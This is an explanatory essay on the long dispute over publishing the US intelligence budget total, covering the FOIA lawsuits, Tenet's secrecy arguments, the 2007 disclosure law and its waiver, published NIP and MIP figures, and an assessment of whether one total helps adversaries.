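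Tenet gave a fuller explanation nine months later in *Declaration of George J. Tenet* (1998). He wrote that the 1998 total was only about $0.1 billion, or less than 0.4 percent, above the 1997 total. He had also checked that published reports did not contain information that would let someone use the total to match sums to particular programs.

By that reasoning, the second total was safe to release largely because it was almost the same as the first. In the Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Spending Increase Impedes Disclosure of 1999 Intelligence Budget* (1999), Aftergood inferred that Tenet was judging the danger by the size of the change. This is a perverse rule for informing taxpayers, who would learn the total when spending barely changed but not when it rose or fell sharply.

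Press reports suggested that the 1999 budget had gone up by much more than 0.4 percent. Aftergood had by then asked the CIA for two figures for that year, the president's request and the appropriation. His requests since 1996 went as follows:

| Figure | When he asked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 1997 | 1996 | CIA released $26.6 billion on October 15, 1997 |
| Appropriation for 1998 | October 1997 | CIA released $26.7 billion on March 20, 1998 |
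| President's request for 1999 | January 1998 | CIA refused on November 23, 1998 |
| Appropriation for 1999 | October 1998 | Tenet set out his refusal in court on April 6, 1999 |

In February 1998 the CIA agreed to speed up its handling of Aftergood's request for the proposed budget figure, because he had cited an urgent public need to know the sum while Congress was still debating it. He had received no answer by August 31, when he sued. The CIA refused in late November, after the new fiscal year had begun. In February 1999 he added the appropriation figure to the suit.

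Tenet had announced both earlier totals in public statements, but he explained the decision to stop in court filings, some of them classified. His main public reason was that foreign governments could combine another total with what they already knew to learn about US priorities and programs. Martin suspected that the CIA wanted to hide a large spending increase. The agency denied this and said she would have accused it of hiding something whichever way the budget had moved. Hogan, who also heard this second case, ruled for the CIA on November 12, 1999.

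Goss later told the House that Clinton himself had decided to withhold the 1999 figure. That does not fit what the CIA told the court. The CIA's *Reply in Support of Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* says that the president had never publicly addressed the 1999 totals, and it defends the refusal as Tenet's decision, made with authority that Clinton had delegated to him.

### Why the releases set no precedent

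The government could lawfully classify the total for 1999 after publishing those for 1997 and 1998, because officials classify particular pieces of information and each year's total is a separate piece. When Tenet declassified one total, he made no decision about the others. Only a statute, a presidential order or a court ruling could have obliged him to publish a total every year, and Aftergood had none of them.

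The closest thing to a presidential order was the 1996 announcement. Martin (1999), in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Summary Judgment*, argued that Tenet, whose power to classify came from the president, could not overrule the president's finding that disclosure was harmless. The CIA answered that Clinton had merely "authorized" Congress to publish the total if it chose, and had never ordered anyone to release the figures for 1999. Hogan agreed. His conclusion is hard to fault legally, since Clinton could have ended the dispute at any time by ordering the release, but did not.

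The Brown Commission's recommendation carried even less legal weight, because the commission had no power to declassify anything. The CIA and Hogan both dismissed the recommendation as nonbinding advice from "private citizens", although commissioners Goss and Norm Dicks were serving in the House and John Warner in the Senate.

Aftergood also could not rely on his success in 1997, because that case had ended in a settlement. Martin argued that the two releases at least proved the new refusal unreasonable, since the two totals already allowed the kind of comparison that Tenet now called dangerous. Hogan instead treated the releases as evidence that Tenet judged each year on its merits, as Tenet had said in October 1997 that he would.

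The remaining route was through Congress. In May 2000 Representative Tim Roemer of Indiana proposed an amendment requiring the DCI to publish the previous year's total appropriation by February 1 of each year. Nancy Pelosi found it hard to believe that releasing a third total would do harm when the first two had not. Heather Wilson of New Mexico objected that the executive branch already had the authority to release the number and that Congress should generally leave such decisions to it. Combest had likewise told the president to release the number himself in 1996, when the White House wanted Congress to act. The House rejected Roemer's amendment 225 to 175.

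## The 2007 law and the figures published since

In 2004, the 9/11 Commission, the independent body that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, revived the proposal. Its members included Roemer, who had lost the House vote four years earlier. The Commission wanted the government to stop keeping secret the overall sums appropriated for national intelligence and for its component agencies, according to its report as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It also wanted Congress to pass a separate appropriations act for intelligence and defend the broad division of the money among different kinds of intelligence work.

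The commissioners argued that the total was safe to publish because it gives little insight into intelligence sources and methods. They wrote that publication would be useful because secrecy about even broad categories makes it "hard to judge priorities and foster accountability". But a single total doesn't show how the money is divided, so readers need the agency figures to judge whether the government favors satellites over human spies. The Commission's argument about accountability therefore mostly supports publishing those figures, the part of its recommendation that Congress later left out.

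The Commission also said that the government already published a great deal of information about its military forces, "including military intelligence". This was only partly true, because the Defense Department's public budget documents identified some tactical intelligence programs but omitted others, and the total for military intelligence was still secret.

Later official summaries understate the recommendation. ODNI says on its budget page that the Commission wanted the intelligence community to declassify its budget and that Congress enacted this in 2007. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2024 that the Commission thought figures below the topline could damage national security. The passage it quotes doesn't show that, because the commissioners wrote that intelligence should not have to disclose as much as the armed forces do, which is compatible with publishing one total for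 each agency.

### From the 2004 reform bill to section 601

Congress acted on much of the Commission's advice within months. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and gave the DNI more control over the national intelligence budget than the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) had previously held. Several proposals that contributed to the act would have made the budget public, but the final version did not.

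The intelligence agencies strongly resisted disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Discloses National Intelligence Program Budget*. Their leaders had given their reasons under oath in response to the federation's lawsuits, and judges had deferred to them. In 2003 Tenet told a federal court that foreign states, terrorists and drug traffickers wanted budget information to identify US weaknesses. He predicted "serious damage" if the total came out. In 2004 John McLaughlin, then acting DCI, argued that even figures from half a century earlier had to stay secret because they "would tend to reveal intelligence methods".

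Other opponents repeated the objections of the 1970s, that totals would reveal trends and that officials would be unable to stop at one number.

The Congressional Research Service observed in February 2007 that the link between disclosure and budget cuts, strong in the early 1990s, had largely disappeared. After the September 11 attacks, few people argued for spending less on intelligence, even among those who thought the agencies had performed badly. A member of Congress could therefore vote to publish the total without seeming to vote for cuts.

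In January 2007 the Senate intelligence committee approved a bill, S. 372, that would have required the government to publish the total for the National Intelligence Program (NIP) only. The committee probably chose this partly because it oversees the NIP and leaves military intelligence to the Armed Services Committee. A combined total would also have been hard to follow because the contents of the military budget kept shifting.

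The requirement became law through a different bill, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, enacted on August 3, 2007. Section 601 required the DNI to publish the NIP appropriation every year. Congress had first declared in 1991 that the total "should" be public, sixteen years before it made disclosure mandatory with the word "shall".

Congress enacted a narrower requirement than either commission had proposed. Section 601 required a single total, with no agency figures, and excluded the military programs that the Brown Commission and Tenet had both included.

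The DNI made the first release under the law on October 30, 2007, announcing that Congress had appropriated $43.5 billion to the NIP for fiscal year 2007. A Washington Post headline that day read "2007 Spying Said to Cost $50 Billion". The Defense Department published its own share more than three years later, which brought the total for the two programs to $63.5 billion. Until then, the public had an exact figure for only about two-thirds of the money.

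The DNI published the number because a statute required it, and the statute did not require the DNI to find that publication was harmless. The release shows that Congress rejected the agencies' judgment that disclosure would harm national security, but not whether the agencies had changed their minds. The Federation of American Scientists commented that officials had sworn such a release would cause that harm, and it read too much into the event when it added that "now it appears that such information may safely be disclosed after all."

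### What the statute requires

The rule is now section 3306 of Title 50 in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. The Code lists one amendment, made by section 364 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010, enacted on October 7, 2010. The amendment replaced the whole section, adding a duty to publish the president's request and adjusting the waiver to match.

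Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Availability to public of certain intelligence funding information* requires the president to disclose the total requested for the National Intelligence Program when sending Congress the annual budget. This went further than the Clinton administration had been willing to go in the 1990s, when it resisted publishing the request even when it accepted release of the appropriation. A request reveals what the executive branch thinks it needs, and it comes out while Congress can still change the amount.

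The first published request, in February 2011, was $55.0 billion for fiscal year 2012. The statute assigns the duty to the president, but in practice the DNI announces the figure, as in ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* treats the DNI's announcement of April 21, 2026 as the disclosure that section 364 requires.

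**The appropriation.** Under subsection (b), the DNI has 30 days from the end of the fiscal year to publish the total that Congress provided for the NIP, which makes October 30 the last day. ODNI published the 2024 figure on October 31, 2024 (Edwards, 2024, *ODNI, DOD Disclose FY24 Appropriated Budget for Intel Programs*), and the 2025 figure on October 31, 2025. Both were a day late by a plain count, although the 2025 announcement cites the 30-day limit as if ODNI had met it. The section sets no penalty for late disclosure.

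The 2007 law requires the government to publish only the "aggregate" amount "appropriated", which is a single number for what Congress provided. The agencies may have spent a different amount. The law therefore does not meet the 1977 objection that the Constitution requires an account of expenditures. If that reading of the Constitution is right, the government must still publish a figure for spending.

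Even the term "appropriated" can be ambiguous. For fiscal year 2013, Congress appropriated $52.7 billion to the NIP, and automatic spending cuts known as sequestration then reduced it to $49.0 billion. ODNI lists the lower figure in its table and gives the higher one in a footnote.

The two deadlines also make it hard to compare a request with the current year's appropriation. When ODNI announced the $81.9 billion request for fiscal year 2026 on June 4, 2025, the latest appropriation it had published was $76.5 billion for 2024, which made the proposed increase look like 7 percent. The increase was nearly 12 percent over the current appropriation, the $73.3 billion for 2025, which ODNI published almost five months later. The 2025 request of $73.4 billion would have been a good substitute, but in some other years the request and the appropriation differed by more than $4 billion. The Brown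 Commission's plan to publish the current appropriation alongside the next request would have avoided the problem.

**The waiver.** Under subsection (c) the president may waive or postpone either disclosure for a given fiscal year. To do so, the president must send the House and Senate intelligence committees two statements:

- an unclassified statement that the disclosure for that year "would damage national security"
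- a statement of the detailed reasons, which may be classified

A statement about the request is due on the day the budget goes to Congress, and one about the appropriation is due by the end of the 30 days, which is when the figures themselves would be due.

Under the original law, presidents could use the waiver only "beginning with fiscal year 2009", according to the U.S. Code's *50 USC 415c*, the section's earlier number. Congress thus guaranteed the release of at least two totals, for 2007 and 2008, even if the president objected. Tenet had stopped after two totals in the 1990s, and under the new law the public would again have two successive years to compare before a president could withhold a total.

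The waiver provision only weakly limits the president. The committees cannot reject a waiver, no judge reviews it in advance, and a postponement has no time limit. The section also does not require anyone to publish the president's statement, though the committees could do so because it is unclassified.

Section 3306 requires the total to be released each year unless the president issues a waiver for that year, whereas in 1999 the total stayed secret unless Aftergood could win in court. To use the waiver, the president must state that disclosure would cause damage. This is a stricter standard than the usual test for classification, which requires only that damage "reasonably could be expected".

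If the president used the waiver only in some years, everyone would also notice the missing figure, and foreign governments might reasonably suspect an unusual change in spending. The president could avoid sending that signal by using the waiver every year, but that would mean routinely setting aside the law.

ODNI lists an appropriation for every year from 2007 to 2025 and a request for every year from 2012 to 2026, so no president used the waiver to withhold any of those figures permanently. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that four administrations thought releasing the total was tolerable. A president who thought it slightly harmful might still have considered a public quarrel over secrecy worse.

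Subsection (d) takes its definition of "National Intelligence Program" from another section of the same title. That definition lets officials designate additional programs as part of the NIP. Officials can therefore change what the published number covers without an amendment to section 3306, and that section does not require them to tell the public about the change.

### The Defense Department's total

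No statute requires the Defense Department to publish the total for the Military Intelligence Program (MIP). The department began publishing it in October 2010, with $27.0 billion for fiscal year 2010, and released the totals for 2007 through 2009 in March 2011. It first published the amount requested for the MIP in February 2012. The public has been able to see both the request and the appropriation for the MIP and the National Intelligence Program only since then.

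The Department of War releases its total by choice, so it gives a reason, which ODNI does not need to do. With the 2027 request, it stated that it had determined that releasing the topline "does not jeopardize any classified activities within the MIP", and it used the same wording for the 2026 appropriation. This statement is more useful to the debate than anything in ODNI's announcements, because the officials responsible for the secrets are saying that the total is safe to release. Each statement covers only one year's figure, much as Tenet's did in 1998, and the department could decline to make one next year.

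Congress has acknowledged the practice but has not required it. In a 2019 law about counterterrorism spending, it found that the intelligence community had recently been releasing past requests and appropriations for both programs, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The law required yearly briefings for the intelligence committees on whether more counterterrorism information could be made public, but it did not mention any obligation to keep publishing the MIP total.

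The gap matters more as the military program's share of the request grows. The MIP accounted for 28 percent of the money requested for the two programs for 2025 and 38 percent for 2027. If the department stopped publishing its total, the statute would still require publication of the NIP figure, but the public would no longer know the size of a program that makes up more than a third of the request.

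### The figures

The table gives the published totals in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Most come from ODNI. The 2026 MIP request comes from the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 MIP appropriation from Newsroom America, and the 2027 requests from ODNI and the Department of War. A dash means that the government published no figure or that the figure is not yet due.

| Fiscal year | NIP request | NIP appropriation | MIP request | MIP appropriation | Total appropriation |
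|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | – | 43.5 | – | 20.0 | 63.5 |
| 2008 | – | 47.5 | – | 22.9 | 70.4 |
| 2009 | – | 49.8 | – | 26.4 | 76.2 |
| 2010 | – | 53.1 | – | 27.0 | 80.1 |
| 2011 | – | 54.6 | – | 24.0 | 78.6 |
| 2012 | 55.0 | 53.9 | – | 21.5 | 75.4 |
| 2013 (after automatic cuts) | 52.6 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 18.6 | 67.6 |
| 2014 | 52.2 | 50.5 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 67.9 |
| 2015 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 66.8 |
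| 2016 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 17.7 | 70.7 |
| 2017 | 54.9 | 54.6 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 73.0 |
| 2018 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 20.7 | 22.1 | 81.5 |
| 2019 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 21.2 | 21.5 | 81.7 |
| 2020 | 62.8 | 62.7 | 23.0 | 23.1 | 85.8 |
| 2021 | 61.9 | 60.8 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 84.1 |
| 2022 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 23.3 | 24.1 | 89.8 |
| 2023 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
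| 2026 | 81.9 | none located | 33.6 | 30.9 | unknown |
| 2027 | 81.9 | – | 50.0 | – | – |

ODNI had to disclose the 2026 NIP appropriation by October 30, 2026, the day the Department of War released the MIP figure. Searches up to early December 2026 found no NIP figure, but ODNI may have published it on time somewhere the searches did not reach.

The $106.3 billion for 2024 is the largest combined appropriation in the table, but the 2010 total was slightly larger after adjusting for inflation. The Congressional Research Service puts the $80.1 billion for 2010 at $110.5 billion in 2025 dollars, and the same price adjustment brings the 2024 total to about $108 billion.

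The difference between a request and an appropriation also doesn't reliably show whether Congress provided more than the president wanted. ODNI includes supplemental funding in the appropriation, but subsection (a) requires disclosure of only the amount in the original budget, and presidents often ask for supplementals after submitting it. Some of the roughly $12 billion by which NIP appropriations exceeded requests from 2022 to 2024 may therefore be money the president asked for later. ODNI has gone further than the law requires at least once, publishing an updated request for 2015 in November 2014, but a reader cannot assume that every request in the table includes everything the president eventually asked for.

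Tenet's totals for 1997 and 1998 included the military programs, so they are better compared with the combined total for 2007 than with NIP spending alone. On that basis, spending rose 139 percent, from $26.6 billion in 1997 to $63.5 billion in 2007. A Congressional Research Service chart lists Tenet's totals as NIP spending, which makes the increase appear to be only 64 percent, from $26.6 billion to $43.5 billion.

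Section 601 applied only from fiscal year 2007, so earlier totals stayed classified until someone asked for them. Aftergood requested the 2006 NIP figure in March 2009 and received it, $40.9 billion, in October 2010. In May 2015 ODNI sent him the 2005 figure, $39.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service found no published totals for 1999 through 2004. Those years include the budgets just before and after the September 11 attacks, the period whose spending the 9/11 Commission had most reason to ask about.

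## The argument that one figure helps adversaries

Tenet gave his fullest public explanation for keeping the total secret in a declaration he signed on March 19, 2003. The CIA filed it on April 4 in Aftergood's lawsuit over the total for fiscal year 2002. Tenet relied mainly on the trend argument, the claim that adversaries can learn about changes in US intelligence by comparing the totals for successive years.

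### Tenet's case

With the declaration he had filed in December 1998, it supplies an argument in four steps:

1. Totals for successive years show how much US intelligence spending rose or fell.
2. A foreign intelligence service can combine that change with other information, some of it stolen, and link it to a particular new program or cutback.
3. The foreign government can then act on what it has learned, by hiding whatever the program looks for or by paying for countermeasures. An expensive collection system loses some or all of its value.
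4. Without an official figure, the foreign service could not be sure of the change.

Tenet compared the problem to a jigsaw puzzle. Foreign services already held some pieces, and an official total would give them the border, which makes the other pieces easier to place. Press estimates were less useful to them because nobody could tell which were right. Tenet did not claim that the total alone would reveal a secret program.

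Tenet's best public support for this argument is a single sentence in his 1998 declaration, where he wrote that the CIA's own analysts study foreign governments' intelligence spending in the same way. They presumably do this because it sometimes produces useful results.

Tenet also argued that a known total would help adversaries find the CIA's money. Congress hides intelligence funds in a limited number of places in the budget. A skilled analyst could add up the suspicious budget lines and compare the sum with the official total. Each further total would allow another check. Congress had authorized the secret transfers, so Tenet counted them as an "intelligence method", which FOIA's Exemption 3 protects.

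Tenet also gave two weaker reasons. He said that publication would free foreign spies to work on something else. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to DCI Tenet* answers that this is an argument for absolute secrecy, and it is right, since any published fact saves a spy the trouble of finding it. Tenet also said that a rise or fall in the appropriation would reveal whether Congress thought existing programs were adequate. The automatic cuts of 2013 are a counterexample, because they helped reduce the NIP by 9 percent in one year even though Congress had not concluded that the country needed less intelligence.

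Tenet's one concrete example of the puzzle pieces fitting together fails because it relies on a percentage of the CIA's budget request, not of the total for all the agencies. In October 2002 he had told a televised congressional hearing that counterterrorism made up nearly 10 percent of the CIA's request for 2002. He argued that this made it even more important to protect the total. But nobody can turn that percentage into dollars without knowing the CIA's request. Ten percent of the $35 billion the press reported for all intelligence would have been $3.5 billion, much too high for the CIA alone. In the next paragraph Tenet called the same figure a percentage of "the overall budget", which may be how the mistake arose.

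### What the judges decided

Judge Hogan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had accepted an earlier version of the argument in November 1999. In his *Memorandum Opinion*, he deferred to Tenet's view that a third consecutive total would provide "too much trend information" and too good a basis for comparison.

Under FOIA, judges decide afresh whether an agency may withhold a record. In national security cases, however, they give substantial weight to the agency's prediction of harm. A sworn declaration is enough if it is reasonably specific, nothing in the record contradicts it and there is no sign of bad faith. Hogan wrote that "the law does not require certainty or a showing of harm". He also noted that Aftergood had offered no conclusive evidence that Tenet's theory about the hidden accounts was implausible. Aftergood had never been allowed to see those accounts, so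 such evidence would have been hard for him to produce.

Aftergood sued again in June 2002, this time representing himself, for the 2002 total. The CIA called the new case "materially indistinguishable" from the old one. Aftergood replied in *Declaration of Steven Aftergood* that an isolated year shows no trend. The CIA had withheld the totals for the three years before 2002 and the year after, so there was no neighboring figure to compare with the 2002 total. Releasing it would therefore reveal less than releasing the 1998 total had, because the 1997 total had already been published.

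This is mostly right, although an adversary could still have compared 2002 with 1998. If the press figure of $35 billion was accurate, spending had risen 31 percent in four years, but an adversary could have guessed that it had gone up after the September 11 attacks without an official total. A bigger limitation is that the reply works only while the totals for neighboring years stay secret, so it can't justify publishing a total every year.

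Aftergood had two other pieces of evidence that would support annual publication:

- The Energy Department published its intelligence appropriation every year, although the money paid for classified programs. It had far fewer programs than the whole community, so its total should have been easier to take apart. The CIA answered that the department's share was less than 1 percent of the whole, which misses the point about arithmetic. The department's programs may have been less sensitive than the CIA's, though.
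- During the 2003 invasion of Iraq the White House publicly asked for extra money for classified activities. Congress publicly provided at least $1,771,180,000 for them.

Judge Ricardo Urbina ruled for the CIA on February 6, 2004. He held that the total "relates to intelligence sources or methods that the DCI must protect", according to Secrecy News' *2002 Intel Budget Total Exempt from FOIA, Court Rules* (2004). Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter, complained that Urbina had not independently reviewed the CIA's claims and added that ordering disclosure would have meant publicly calling Tenet a liar. In September, Urbina refused to reconsider.

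The same judge heard Aftergood's suit over budget figures from 1947 to 1970, in which the CIA relied only on the protection for intelligence methods. *Declaration of John E. McLaughlin* states that old totals, viewed across many decades, would still help foreign services trace how the money moved. It also discloses that the CIA had been unable to reconstruct its own total for 1965.

Aftergood pointed out that figures for 1953 to 1955 had already become public through a former congressman's files, with no identifiable damage. Urbina gave this little weight. In February 2005 he wrote that the law entrusts the judgment to the CIA's director and "not the plaintiff", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Public denied access to CIA's decades-old budget information* (2005). He made an exception for 1963 because the CIA had once released that year's figure by accident.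 *CIA Budget Revealed 42 Years Late* (2005) reported that the agency then confirmed it had spent $550 million in 1963.

In all three cases the judges decided who was entitled to predict the harm, without finding that the prediction was correct. Under the standard they applied, the CIA could win even if the prediction was wrong, so the rulings are weak evidence for the trend argument.

Hogan also read two classified declarations, so Tenet may have had better evidence for this argument than the public has seen. An intelligence official who had read Tenet's second declaration told the Secrecy & Government Bulletin that it strengthened the CIA's case but that the matter was "still a judgment call".

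### Reading a rise and a fall

The government has published the NIP total for 19 consecutive years, so it is possible to test whether a foreign analyst could trace a change in the total to a particular program. The NIP appropriation rose 6.7 percent, from $71.7 billion in 2023 to $76.5 billion in 2024, and then fell 4.2 percent to $73.3 billion in 2025.

The 2024 figure includes supplemental funding, so the simplest explanation is emergency money that Congress did not repeat. The totals would also fit a large satellite purchase in 2024, a program that officials moved into the NIP for only that year, or even a new secret program that tripled in cost while officials cut nearly everything else. The table shows the arithmetic.

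| Invented explanations, in billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published NIP total | 71.7 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| **One-time cost:** ordinary spending | 71.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| Supplemental, satellite or transferred program | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| **New program:** existing programs | 71.7 | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| New secret program | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

An analyst who assumed that a falling total meant a shrinking effort would get the second explanation exactly backwards.

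Inflation makes it uncertain even whether the agencies' purchasing power rose or fell. The total rose 2.2 percent from 2023 to 2025. If the agencies' costs rose 3 percent a year, they could buy about 3.7 percent less at the end of that period. Analysts can look up general inflation, but they don't know how fast the cost of satellites or cleared engineers is rising.

The total for the Military Intelligence Program helps the analyst a little. It rose by nearly 7 percent in 2024, as Edwards reported, and fell by about the same percentage in 2025. If officials had moved a program from one budget to the other and back, the two totals would have moved in opposite directions, so the analyst can rule that out as the main cause. Tenet was right that extra figures allow extra inferences, but even with this one the analyst is far from identifying a particular program.

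Large changes can also fail to show up in the total. A 2013 leak of a detailed budget showed that the CIA's budget had overtaken the NSA's, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Whistleblower Reveals U.S. Spy Agencies' Secret Budget*, and nobody could have known this from the published figures.

### How big a program has to be

A new program is noticeable in the total only if it is large compared with the changes that happen anyway. Over the 18 year-to-year changes between 2007 and 2025, the NIP appropriation rose by an average of 3.1 percent. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the changes vary around that average, was 5.1 percentage points.

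By a common rule of thumb, a change is unusual if it is more than two standard deviations from the average. For a budget of $73.3 billion, two standard deviations are about $7.4 billion. If everything else grew at the average rate, a new program would have to cost more than that in its first year, about a tenth of the NIP, to make the change in the total unusual. A $1 billion program would add only 1.4 percent.

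This estimate is rough because it rests on only 18 changes. The reason the total fell in 2013 was well known, so an analyst might reasonably leave that year out, which lowers the threshold to about $6.2 billion.

A foreign service with good sources could detect a smaller program. If it knew enough about supplementals, transfers and individual agencies to explain half of the usual scatter, a program of about $3.7 billion would stand out. The jigsaw argument is most convincing here, because the total is more useful to someone who already has many of the pieces. But a service with sources that good may learn about the new program directly from them.

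Tenet's own threshold was lower. He refused to release the 1999 total, and Martin cited credible reports that it was around $29 billion, which would have been an increase of about 8.6 percent. The combined total for national and military intelligence has since risen by more than that in three years (2008, 2018 and 2023), and the government published all three increases.

Even an analyst who correctly inferred a new $8 billion program from the total would not know how to respond, because the total doesn't show what the program does or which country it targets. A government would need to hide things from overhead view if the money were for a satellite, but watch its own officials if it were for a recruitment drive.

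The Congressional Research Service reported in 2007 that some supporters of disclosure argued that few countries could exploit such information after the Soviet collapse, and that terrorist groups could not. The point about countries is weaker now because China can afford elaborate countermeasures. The point about terrorists still seems right. Tenet worried that foreign governments would pass their analysis on to groups such as al-Qaeda, but that analysis would have to be much more specific than a total to help them.

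### Finding the hidden accounts

Tenet was right that repeated disclosure could, in principle, confirm a guess about hidden money that a single disclosure could not. An analyst with a list of 40 suspicious budget lines, each either entirely intelligence money or entirely something else, would face about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. If those combinations were spread evenly over 1,000 possible totals, one published total would leave about 1.1 billion of them. If each further year were equally informative, a second total would leave about 1.1 million, a third about 1,100 and a fourth only one.

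The real accounts are much harder to analyze because a broad heading in the defense budget can contain some intelligence money and a lot of other money, in proportions that outsiders don't know. The analyst then has 40 unknown amounts and one equation. Each additional year adds one equation but also 40 new amounts. The analyst would need 40 years of totals to solve for the proportions even if they never changed, and no number of totals is enough if they do.

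Tenet attached to his declarations a 1996 reconstruction of the intelligence budget by John Pike, a budget analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, as an example of what a skilled analyst could do. Pike then testified for Aftergood that he had tried to use the official totals for 1997 and 1998 to find where the published budget contained the intelligence money, and could not.

The CIA objected that Pike deserved no deference. In *Plaintiff's Reply in Support of His Motion for Summary Judgment*, Aftergood answered that Pike was the right person to ask, since the CIA had presented him as sophisticated and he had no access to secrets. If Pike could not do it, Aftergood argued, probably no hostile analyst could. That goes too far, because Tenet was worried about analysts who also had stolen documents, and Pike had none. His failure is good evidence of what the public record allows, but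 much weaker evidence of what Russian or Chinese intelligence could do.

The Federation of American Scientists also called the argument circular, because the government scattered the money to hide the total and then said it had to hide the total to protect the scattering. This criticism is only partly fair, because scattering the money also conceals how much each agency gets. The government has continued to conceal those amounts in the nearly two decades since the NIP total became public.

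### How secret the total was

By the early 2000s, journalists regularly printed estimates of the total. The Washington Post's *Cloak Over the CIA Budget* (1999) called it "something of an open secret", and in May 2002 the Post reported that the budget had reached almost $35 billion. The American Prospect's *Top Secret Sometimes* (2002) described how to reach a fairly accurate total by working backward from the Pentagon's budget. In that article, Aftergood said the figure was "definitely still secret" but "also relatively obvious".

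The government has not published a total for 2002, so nobody can check that estimate. *$44 B Intelligence Budget* (Lewis, 2005) recounts two later figures that are easier to test. In December 2004, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, used scraps of public information to estimate the intelligence budget at around $41 billion. In the fall of 2005, Mary Margaret Graham, the deputy director of national intelligence for collection, told a conference in San Antonio that it was $44 billion. The press treated her remark as a slip, though Lewis added later that it may not have been one.

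ODNI eventually released NIP totals of $39.8 billion for 2005 and $40.9 billion for 2006. Lewis's number was within about 3 percent of the 2005 total. Graham's was 7.6 percent above the 2006 total and closer to the 2007 total of $43.5 billion.

Both comparisons assume that the speaker meant national intelligence only. Military intelligence received another $20.0 billion in 2007, so if Lewis was estimating the whole budget, he was probably about a third too low. A foreign reader in 2005 would not have known which budget either number was for.

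These near misses show that the approximate size of the budget was not much of a secret. They weaken the trend argument less than supporters of disclosure tend to assume, because that argument concerns changes in the budget. A reader who compared Lewis's $41 billion with Graham's $44 billion would have inferred a 7 percent rise, but the NIP rose by 2.8 percent from 2005 to 2006. An estimate that is off by 3 percent gives a good idea of the budget's size but almost no idea of a change of about 3 percent. Tenet was therefore right that adversaries would learn something from official totals that they could not get reliably from the press, although they would learn only of a small and ambiguous change.

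### One very large program

The case for secrecy is strongest when a single program is large enough to change the total noticeably. Suppose the government starts a secret program that costs $15 billion in its first year and puts all of it in the NIP. If other spending grows at the usual rate, the total rises from $73.3 billion to about $90.5 billion, or 23 percent. The largest annual rise since 2007 was 9.2 percent.

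Inflation could not explain that, and Congress would probably have debated an emergency of that size in public. A foreign service could reasonably conclude that a very expensive program had begun, and estimate its cost to within a few billion dollars. It would not know what the program was, but it would have reason to look for it and could assign spies to the task. Other clues, such as construction or a burst of hiring, would then be easier to interpret. In this case, each step of Tenet's argument is plausible.

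The president must publish the request when the budget goes to Congress, normally months before the fiscal year begins, so a foreign government could learn of the jump before the agencies had spent any of the money.

Officials could hide part of the jump by expanding the program gradually. If the same program grew by $3 billion a year for five years, it would add about 4 percentage points to the total's growth in the first year and less after that, which is within the normal year-to-year variation. Over the five years, the total would rise by about 37 percent, only slightly more than the 33 percent rise from 2006 to 2011. A patient analyst might notice the increase but would have much less reason to suspect a single program. The government could also put the money in an ordinary defense account, outside both intelligence totals.

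The military budget has already shown such a jump, with the request for the Military Intelligence Program rising by 49 percent for 2027. Neither the request nor the appropriation had ever risen by more than about 20 percent in a year. The Department of War still judged the figure safe to publish. Its officials know what is behind the increase, so their judgment is strong evidence that revealing a sudden jump need not be dangerous. That evidence would be weaker if most of the increase came from existing programs moved under a new heading.

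In June 2003, Canada's security intelligence service published its projected spending for the 2002–2003 fiscal year, which was $256 million, 30 percent more than two years earlier. It also published projections for several years ahead. Aftergood cited the disclosure to the court as evidence that a close US ally did not share Tenet's fears.

### Whether anyone has documented harm

When Tenet signed his 2003 declaration, the totals for 1997 and 1998 had been public for about five years. The declaration's public text mentions no harm from either disclosure. An example of harm would have been far more persuasive than a prediction, so the omission weakens his argument, though he may have included one in the classified version.

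Officials have also reported no harm when announcing the totals since 2007, and the Department of War has called its recent totals safe to release. But these are the government's own judgments at the time of release, and they are no substitute for a later investigation, which would probably be classified.

The damage Tenet described would also be hard to detect. If a foreign government moved a laboratory underground after studying US budgets, the CIA might notice only that its satellites could no longer photograph it. The agency would have little way of knowing that a budget total had contributed.

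Officials who thought the totals were causing serious damage could have asked the president to use the waiver, but no president withheld an appropriation figure from 2007 to 2025. This is reasonable evidence against large and obvious damage, but much weaker evidence against small losses that nobody could trace.

Even if all 19 of those appropriation figures were harmless and officials would have noticed any harm, the record would leave some doubt. If each release carried a 15 percent risk of harm, 19 harmless releases in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The record also provides little evidence about very large secret programs, because the NIP total never rose by as much as 10 percent in any one year of that period.

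## Whether publishing the total leads to further disclosures

Opponents of publication argued that once a total was public, people would ask what it included and why it had changed, and officials would reveal further secrets in explaining it. In the Congressional Research Service's summary, they believed it was "practically impossible to limit disclosure to total figures".

Woolsey, the most persistent advocate of this view in the 1990s, warned the House intelligence committee in February 1994 that the details would educate "the rulers of North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Libya, terrorist groups, and others". Ten years later Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska called publication "a slippery slope". He said that after the first number it would be "just a matter of minutes" before someone called for more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intel Budget Disclosure and the Myths of Secrecy*.

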